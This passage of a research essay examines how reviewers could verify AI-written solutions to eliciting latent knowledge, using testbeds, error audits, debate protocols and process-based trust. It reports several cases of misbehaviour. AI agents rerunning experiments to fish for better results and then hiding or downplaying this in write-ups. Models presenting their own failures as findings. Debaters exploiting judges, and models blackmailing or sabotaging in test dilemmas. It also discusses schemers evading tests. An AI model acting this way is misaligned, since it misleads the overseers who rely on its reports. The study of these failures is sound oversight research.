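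- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training *may* still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the method has no preference among systems that do equally well in training.

The second result still applies when a testbed is added to the training data. The experimenters know what they planted, so they can reward correct answers about it, but a system that simulates the experimenters would earn the same rewards and give wrong answers only where the experimenters would.

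A reviewer can't use the theorem to reject every proposed solution, because it doesn't cover methods that have some reason to favour honest systems, perhaps because they look at how the model computes its answers. But the reviewer can ask the AI system why its method would prefer a direct translator to the other reporter when both have perfect scores. If the system can only reply that the method passed its tests, the proposal hasn't dealt with the original problem.

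Friedl and colleagues also define honesty exactly. A system answers honestly if it gives the value it considers most probable, given everything it observes. They assume that the system's beliefs form a causal model with the same variables people use. They therefore don't address the difficulty of finding beliefs in a real network whose concepts may be unlike ours, which they list as a limitation.

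### Planted knowledge and natural knowledge

A method could also pass because planted knowledge is unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and compared their activations on the first few words. The differences revealed the subject of the training even though the text was unrelated to it. When they amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the model answered a request for a joke with baking instructions.

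An AI investigator with access to these differences identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary, broad chat training left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues think the narrow training made the models overfit because every example concerned the same subject.

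This had already affected one testbed. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their secret-word model without any unrelated text, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on it. They fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related data. Minder and colleagues found that such mixing removes most of the traces but can weaken the planted belief, and they can't rule out other artefacts. Cywiński and colleagues think secrets that arise naturally, over many stages of training, may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to extract.

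Models may also not believe what experimenters plant in them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex, without any intent to deceive. A model that lies while playing a secret agent may regard the scene as fiction. Prompts can even change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise, so it may have believed its false statements about itself.

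They had hoped to avoid these problems by training known beliefs into models, but concluded that this mostly shifts the difficulty to confirming that the model holds the belief. Training on documents about an invented fact doesn't always produce a real belief, particularly if the fact is implausible, so experimenters have to check for one as they would for any other belief. The better they train a model to hide the fact, the less its behavior will show that it believes it.

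Uncertainty about whether a model believes the planted fact makes both passes and failures harder to interpret. If the model never believed the fact, a method that doesn't report it may be working correctly.

The gender model partly avoids this, because its belief affects its advice even while it denies having one. Smith and colleagues consider such tests promising, though the tests work only for beliefs that change behaviour, and a model could still be acting out a role. They say that nobody can currently test whether methods developed on simple cases work on real strategic deception, but they don't claim that the methods will fail.

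### More varied testbeds

Supporters of testbeds can reply that no single one has to be realistic if researchers use enough different kinds. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this because nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble, and their results support it. The best text-completion tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training. On models trained on conversations with the stronger secrecy training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who had built only the first kind would have been far too optimistic about how well the tools work.

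Variety also helps answer the objection that planted knowledge is artificial. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) use censored Chinese models, which withhold things they know and weren't built for the test. If a method works both on these models and on models with planted secrets, its success is less likely to be due to how models store planted secrets.

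Finke and colleagues deliberately add a gap in ability between the model and its overseer. This addresses a different doubt, because a method that relies on the overseer recognising the right answer will fail on the hard cases. Experimenters could vary the gap and measure how quickly a method gets worse, but whether the trend would continue beyond human ability depends on how results from easy tasks generalise to hard ones.

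A reviewer with an AI-written solution would do best to commission new test models after receiving it. Most of these testbeds are public, so the AI could have fitted its method to them, deliberately or not. Wen and colleagues' agents found many shortcuts in data that people had tried hard to make resistant to them. New models would make this much less likely.

The test models would still contain only secrets that people can write down. Experimenters can make the overseer as weak as they like, but they need to know the hidden fact to plant it or score an answer about it. If a predictor tracks the diamond using concepts that no person has, or knows a fact that nobody has discovered, no experimenter can build a test model with the same knowledge and score its answers.

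## Errors that reviewers miss, and AI help in finding them

After running every test they can think of, a reviewer still has to decide what the results mean, and an AI system can unintentionally mislead them at this step. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, consider systems that make mistakes but don't deliberately sabotage research. They argue that such a system's research could pass extensive human checks and still lead developers to deploy a dangerous model.

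### Tasks on which human judgement goes wrong

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though it may still be easy to judge. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a photograph contain a bus, for example, but almost anyone can tell whether it does.

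The dangerous tasks are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people's errors all tend in the same direction, asking more people won't average them out. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. They abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. This kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, people might discover a mistake only after deploying a misaligned system, when it could be too late to correct it.

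One such task is working out what an experiment implies about a property that nobody can measure directly. Researchers can't safely test a very capable AI by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and models with planted faults. A reviewer has the same difficulty when deciding what an ELK method's success on planted secrets implies about knowledge that nobody planted.

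Another is combining many results into one overall probability, which people can get wrong even when every result is correct.

### Why an AI system's errors may be harder to see

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because developers train it to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but reviewers catch none of them, so every paper passes review, including those that are wrong.

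The remaining mistakes may also differ from the ones people make. For instance, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would show the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it, even though it would take seconds to fix. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from wording that no reviewer would find suspicious.

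AI agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, and an AI reviewer built from the same model may then miss them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how strongly such errors are correlated in panels of AI judges. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for panels of MiniMax models. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth about

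*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.95, nine judges are worth about 1.05 independent judges, and with *ρ* = 0.68 they are worth 1.4. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent either. A reviewer who asks nine AI systems to check a proposal may therefore learn little more than one of them could have told them.

AI agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Agents may eventually design the measures people use to judge research, and a flaw in such a measure would affect every later result optimised against it. Finally, a correct solution may depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that a model has learned from vast amounts of data and can't explain in a way people can follow. ELK seems especially prone to this last problem, because a worst-case solution has to cover predictors whose concepts are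 nothing like ours.

### Sound papers that add up to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new AI system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence is much weaker than it looks, even if nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

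A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that an ELK method works, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. If the reviewer treats the papers as independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1 (2<sup>10</sup>), which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the method fails.

Now suppose all ten papers assume that networks store planted facts in the same way as natural ones. There is a 10% chance that this is false, and in that case a bad method would produce the same ten results as a good one. Relative to a good method, a bad method then produces these results with probability

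0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

The chance that the method fails is 0.101/1.101, or about 9.2%, roughly 90 times the first estimate. More papers with the same assumption could never bring it below 9.1%. Similarly, adding reviewers doesn't help find a flaw if none of them can see it.

Some of these connections are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are harder to find, because a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

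Reviewers could ask an AI agent to select a few key papers, but then they would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead write a few new papers that summarise what the whole body of research found. Developers would score the new papers by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would have much less to read, although the new papers might well repeat an assumption that all the old ones shared.

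A single complete proof would avoid the problem, because the reviewer would not need to combine evidence. But a reviewer might rely on a proof, some testbed results and a failed search for counterexamples that all use the same definition of what a predictor knows. If that definition were wrong, all three could mislead the reviewer.

### Mistakes in AI-written research

Current AI systems make plenty of mistakes that people can find. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

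*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the previous round, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and people still had to find and fix each mistake. One of those mistakes resembles what an ELK reviewer would have to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the conclusions might miss this problem, which checking the settings would reveal.

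Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe write-ups that were misleading without being directly untrue. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The better result achieved 15% of that method's improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye could discover this because they had the transcripts. A reviewer of an ELK solution should therefore ask for the full record of the work, including the failed attempts.

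Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest audit of the papers themselves, checking 75 that five AI systems had written about computer systems problems. Their own system, also called ScientistOne, wrote 15 of them.

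| What the audit checked | Worst result among the other four systems | ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|
| Cited works exist | 79% of references | All 337 references |
| Rerunning the code gives the reported score | 42% of papers | 12 of 12 papers |
| The paper describes what the code does | 20% of papers | 14 of 15 papers |

ScientistOne has to attach a source, such as a line in an experiment log, to each claim as it writes, and a separate component then checks the claim against that source. Meng and colleagues designed both the system and the audit, which may partly explain ScientistOne's lead. A reviewer could still reasonably demand a source for each claim in an ELK solution. Checking claims against their sources would catch invented experiments, and code that implements a different method from the one in the proof. It wouldn't catch a missing scenario, since there is no claim to check. Meng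 and colleagues also leave out claims about theoretical properties, which they say are harder to check automatically because they require expert judgement.

These studies measure how often mistakes occur, not how often human reviewers would have caught them. On AI reviewers, the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even the most capable models still miss hidden errors, and that automated reviews can be too lenient or open to manipulation. Alignment researchers also seem to have few independent checks to learn from. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited a replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. This is a rough indication at best, because only ten papers were included and one person classified them.

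Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct measurement. One team would have an AI system hide errors in research papers, and another team would look for them with AI help. This would measure how often human reviewers detect errors, at least of the kinds the first team thought to hide.

### How debate narrows a question

Scalable oversight methods use AI systems to try to improve human judgement. One approach is decomposition, in which a system breaks a hard question into easier ones, and people's answers to those determine the answer to the original question. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Developers can train both systems to win, hoping that honest arguments are easier to defend.

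Recursive debate combines the two approaches. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which the first system has written a large change to a program:

1. The second system claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
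3. The second system disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code.
4. The first system cites the library's documentation.
5. The second system replies that the installed version of the library differs from the documentation.
6. A person checks which version is installed.

The person has settled the dispute without reading the program. They only needed to understand one narrow question, because each system had a reason to steer towards its opponent's weakest point.

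A debate about an ELK method could go equally well. If the debaters disagreed about the penalty on computation time, they might narrow the dispute to how many of the predictor's variables an honest reporter has to read. A judge could then settle it with a little arithmetic.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Recursive debate has a serious weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even if both debaters know one exists.

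Suppose the dishonest debater presents 1,000 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. An honest debater who has to pick one to challenge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. Usually they pick a true one, the other side defends it successfully, and the judge accepts a false conclusion. The honest debater can insist that there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument. Barnes reported in 2020 that this had happened in experiments without anyone planning it.

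One way to avoid the problem is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. In the programming example, the first system would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This gives up much of debate's appeal, because debaters could otherwise spell out only the parts in dispute.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate instead. It works roughly like this:

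1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

In the example with 1,000 subclaims, Bob can assign each one a probability of 99.9%. Alice doesn't know which subclaim is false either, so she can't reliably point to a probability that is wrong. But Bob's estimates imply that, on average, one subclaim is false, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw to win.

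Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using computational effort comparable to hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. If every efficient argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. They reasonably consider this the safe way to fail, since people should be suspicious of an argument that requires many vague judgements to be exactly right.

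Their own paper contains a small example of an error that its authors missed at first. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because the definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three of the authors found and corrected the mistake. Definitions would also be the hardest part of an ELK proof to check.

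### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the single advocate had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with one advocate than with two, and many of the human judges' errors occurred because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. A reviewer who reads an AI system's argument for its own solution is in a similar position to these judges.

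Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Judges chose between two statements, one of them true, about a little-known scientific or technological development such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers also tested AI judges and a single advocate.

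| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single advocate | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate with several judges and weighted voting | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but 58% isn't far above the 50% they would have got by guessing. They started below 50% because the experiment deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the subject. When the final question was about something related that the debate hadn't covered, the improvement was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The results for AI judges were mixed, and Sonnet's decline was not quite statistically significant.

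Groups of judges could also talk themselves out of the right answer. On panels of similar judges, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. On more varied panels, the reverse was true. A developer choosing reviewers for an ELK solution should probably look for people who disagree about how to approach the problem.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a situation closer to that of an ELK reviewer, in which the judge can see the whole proposed solution. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a second criticises or endorses the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In three of five combinations of models, the judge performed better than when it heard only from the solver, and it approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less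 often.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and longer debates added almost nothing. Reviewers can therefore get most of the benefit from one good critique, as long as they check it themselves. But with five combinations, these conditions are only a well-supported hypothesis, and Elasky and colleagues don't know whether they apply to problems whose answers a computer can't check.

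All these questions had known answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges. Detective stories are a little closer to questions without a clear answer, because the author knows who did it but the evidence supports more than one interpretation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in such stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies.

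Rewriting one side's argument moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But training an AI system to win debates would also select for arguments that change verdicts.

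Training by debate can still be useful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports evidence that it makes models exploit their grading less than ordinary training on AI feedback does. According to Carro and colleagues, this was the first such evidence. They also describe an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

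A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a false belief. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can use accurate statements to steer how the judge interprets the evidence. For instance, a reviewer might correctly conclude that an ELK method passed every test but wrongly believe that the tests covered the cases that matter.

### What an ELK judge would have to get right

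The theory of debate assumes that people answer the small questions at the end correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that their protocol takes as correct. The protocol can therefore help people work out what their judgements imply, but it can't correct a judgement that nearly everyone gets wrong. This assumption is awkward for ELK, which matters most when people are mistaken.

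Some disputes about an ELK proposal would end in questions that people can answer, such as how many operations a reporter needs or whether a formula appears in the code. Others would end in harder questions, such as whether a predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, or whether an imagined scenario is coherent. The judges of the ELK prize found questions like these difficult even after years of work on the problem. Bowkis and colleagues object more generally that some pieces of a fuzzy task will be fuzzy too. They think breaking up the task is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

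Debate theory also covers some questions better than others. The main theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply to questions for which a "yes" and a "no" each have an argument that people could check in a reasonable time. One scenario in which an ELK method fails may be enough to show that it fails, but there may be no argument of manageable length showing that a method works in every scenario. In that case, the theorems provide no guarantee.

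Even if such an argument exists, it may not be stable. Suppose it divides all possible predictors into 1,000 classes and shows that the method works in each. If the argument for each class independently has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance. With 99.9% for each class, this falls to 37%. A judge would have to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9% on questions about knowledge and coherence, which no judge can plausibly do. Prover-estimator debate would probably reject an argument like this, even if it were correct.

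Existing protocols also don't handle evidence that shares hidden assumptions. In most of them, the answers to the small questions combine in a simple way, like the steps of a deductive argument. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment requires combining many uncertain results that depend on each other in complicated ways. They want researchers to test new protocols on problems that experts can judge and non-experts can't, so that researchers can use the experts' answers to check whether the non-experts improved.

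For now, debate is much more useful for rejecting an ELK solution than for accepting one, because a critic that finds a real counterexample can lead the reviewer through it step by step. If the critic loses, the solution may be sound, the critic may have missed a flaw, or it may have found one but been unable to explain it to a reviewer who doesn't share its concepts. The reviewer can't tell which happened from the transcript.

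## Trusting the system when its output cannot be checked

A reviewer may work through the proofs, the test results and the debates and still not know whether a proposed solution to ELK is right, and can then only examine the system that produced it. Similarly, few patients can follow a surgeon's reasoning, so they ask how the surgeon's earlier patients did. No AI system has a comparable record on worst-case ELK, because nobody has solved it, so developers would have to build a record on other research and show that success there predicts success on worst-case ELK.

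### Judging the producer

Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and contrasts it with output-focused evaluation, which judges a piece of work by its content. For example, to find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can read it and try to follow the physics, or you can look into the peer review process and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

Most real judgements combine the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi for the night of a murder because it is detailed and consistent. But the detective also assumes that Bob couldn't have made up so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have, and the alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, an elegant argument for an ELK method is good evidence only if the system could not easily have written one for an unsound method.

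Carlsmith also describes an employer who can catch innocent bugs in an employee's code but not bugs that the employee hides on purpose. How far the employer can trust code that passes review then depends heavily on how likely the employee is to be a saboteur. As an invented example, suppose an honest employee's work has a serious flaw 20% of the time and review catches 90% of those flaws, while a saboteur's work is always flawed and review never catches it. If there is a 1% chance that the employee is a saboteur, work that passes review is flawed about 3.6% of the time. If the chance is 20%, this rises to about 25%. Even a review that caught every honest mistake would only lower this to 24%, so the employer would do better to find out more about the employee.

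Developers can study how an AI system behaves in many situations and try to observe its reasoning and motives directly. If they could confirm that it was trying its best, they would have a good reason to trust work they didn't understand, though tools that could confirm this would come close to solving ELK. Weaker tools that only rule out certain kinds of deception would still help.

The easiest way to observe a model's reasoning is to read what it writes before it answers, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term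 aim of fully understanding how networks work and towards research that could help within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations.

### Automating the experiments first

Carlsmith thinks developers can build up trust in stages:

1. Automate experimental alignment research, which people can judge about as well as they judge physics or biology.
2. Have the automated researchers run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself, such as how models generalise, which kinds of AI assistance help human judges, and how to detect scheming.
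3. Use the results to train and vet AI systems for conceptual research.
4. Have those systems do the conceptual research, including problems like ELK.

The first stage is going fairly well where results can be scored on a benchmark, as they could for Chen and colleagues' agents. But such benchmarks measure common alignment failures, and Anthropic's announcement of that work describes measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging.

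The plan would be circular if building a trustworthy AI conceptual researcher first required major conceptual advances. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't, just as you wouldn't necessarily need to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics. He concedes that someone would still have to combine the experimental evidence to judge whether the system is safe to use, and that this is partly conceptual work.

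Carlsmith also requires only that the systems match the best human experts, and people can keep reviewing their work. Such systems are much easier to make trustworthy than a superintelligence, but they may not be able to solve ELK, since the best human experts have not. Carlsmith is counting on them to do far more research of that quality than people have had time for.

### From easy problems to hard ones

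Many second-stage experiments would test whether good work on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Suppose people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Developers train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it would do on level 3.

This evidence is missing where it is most needed. Like a direct translator and a human simulator, a model that finds the right answer and one that finds the answer graders will accept give different answers only at level 3, where nobody can judge which is right.

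Developers can close part of the gap by training with less knowledgeable graders. If students who understand only level 1 give the feedback and experts then grade level 2, a model that has learned to please the students will do badly. But a model that has learned to satisfy the best-informed person likely to check its work will pass. Carlsmith adds that the approach doesn't work on scheming models, because they can behave well at every level that people test.

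Another option is to train a model to imitate a researcher people already trust, using enough of that researcher's work that the model can approach new problems the same way. Carlsmith is very uncertain whether this would work, even in principle, but thinks it would be easy to investigate.

Bowkis and colleagues make a more general objection, which distinguishes the "true task", the job people want done, from the "training proxy", the easier job used for training. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system that gets good at the proxy may have learned what makes models honest, which would help with the true task, but it can only learn what the existing tests measure. If those tests miss one dishonest model in five, a system that predicts their results perfectly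 will miss the same models, and nobody could tell this from its score.

Developers could avoid this problem by learning to evaluate the true task, but they couldn't do that in the first place. Otherwise they need a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the model's performance on that task without checking it. Carlsmith's automated experiments are meant to supply something like this. So the two sides disagree more about whether experiments on tasks people can judge could ever provide what is missing than about what that is.

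Models already do well on fuzzy tasks such as writing, which makes some people more optimistic. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so models could learn it from human feedback. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how models will do on tasks where human feedback is systematically wrong.

### Rediscovering known results

Research that people have finished could provide a harder test. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reproduce them. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) proposes holding out the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 and seeing how much of it AI agents can discover. Bowkis and colleagues would also give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from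 a completed project, then compare its progress from there with people's. They point out that older, weaker models have more to rediscover, because their training data ends earlier.

Such a test can catch a model that merely repeats expert opinion, because experts are sometimes wrong and later change their minds. For instance, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. A model trained only on earlier text that told complexity theorists what most of them believed would probably have endorsed it. A reviewer could build a similar test from the history of ELK by giving the proposals from ARC's contest to a model trained only on text from before 2022, and counting how many of the published counterexamples it finds. Today's best models have probably read those counterexamples, so somebody would have to train a new model on old text, which Carlsmith notes is much more expensive.

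One commenter on Clymer's essay argued that the model must not be able to tell original research from problems whose answers people already know, or it could behave well only on the known problems. Withholding enough knowledge to prevent this might make the model much worse at research.

The test also uses only discoveries that people later understood and accepted. If a correct solution to ELK depends on concepts that people can't follow, a model's record on string theory may be weak evidence of its reliability on ELK.

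In a later essay, on what he calls "human-like philosophy", Carlsmith identifies a kind of research for which no such test may exist. People can grade a forecast once the events have happened, and they can learn whether a safety argument was right about a low-stakes system. Philosophers never get this kind of feedback. They might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, try this definition on strange cases, and revise either the definition or their intuitions, but even if they end up agreeing, nobody can look up whether they are right.

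Deciding what an unfamiliar predictor "knows" raises a similar problem. Carlsmith suspects that for some concepts, there is no objectively correct way to apply them to new cases, only ways that people would or wouldn't endorse. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to know how people would apply them, so the main challenge is getting it to use that knowledge. He also thinks many borderline cases matter little, and ELK excludes some of them by considering only clear-cut questions. But someone has to decide which questions are clear-cut, and if an AI system does so, no held-out discovery could show that it decided correctly.

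### Training for good habits of research

Clymer's essay responds to an objection about "slop". According to this objection, people want AI help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so any AI they train will absorb their bad judgement and produce plausible nonsense.

Clymer replies that graders only need to recognise good research habits, such as changing your mind in response to evidence and identifying the important uncertainties, and can do this without knowing the right answers. To keep their own opinions from affecting the grades, they would grade work on questions they have no strong views on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways, let them research and debate an important question for the equivalent of many months, and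 take their combined answer.

If this works, the agents could form much better opinions than the people who graded them. Clymer therefore doesn't expect anyone to need ELK methods for superintelligence, and thinks agents that "vaguely try to be helpful" and stay that way will be enough. Clymer acknowledges that the plan requires agents that aren't badly misaligned to begin with. An agent whose goal is human approval would appear to seek the truth for as long as people could check its answers.

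Commenters weren't convinced. One said that "slop" means work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. Training a model to look as though it has good research habits could produce such work. Clymer answered that the agents would also learn to look for subtle errors, as long as people could identify such errors in training. That answer doesn't cover errors that people can't identify, which are the ones that worry a reviewer of an ELK solution.

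Another objection was that most models will fall somewhere between honest researchers and schemers, with unclear or unstable goals. Clymer pointed out that people are like this too, but governments and other institutions still tend to correct their mistakes over time. The critic replied that most groups of people asked to solve alignment would eventually drift into doing something else, and that AI systems could drift in ways nobody has experience with. Neither side had much evidence, because nobody has run such a group of AI agents for long enough to find out.

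### How far alignment training has carried over

More direct evidence comes from training a model to behave well in one setting and testing it in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

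Researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little until the examples also included ethical reasoning. They then tried training it on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
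| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same, with more examples (about 85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

(A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

The last two models look equally good on this test. But in a broader automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues, the model trained to give advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test hadn't reduced misbehaviour in general. They warn that such training is risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model they had trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never resorts to blackmail, but it misbehaves in very different situations far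 more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results are partly good news for Carlsmith's plan. Training sometimes carries over to quite different situations, and researchers can find out by experiment which kinds of training do. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement also survived further training. But Kutasov and colleagues could tell the two equally good models apart only because they had a second test that people could score. They don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they say their audits can't rule out situations in which even Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action.

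In another experiment in May 2026, Anthropic trained two models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The two models could end up with different values. Developers can use this to influence how training generalises, but it also means they can't predict a model's behaviour from its final training examples alone.

By December, the evidence overall was not very encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which the best of many methods generalised well but the obvious one did not.

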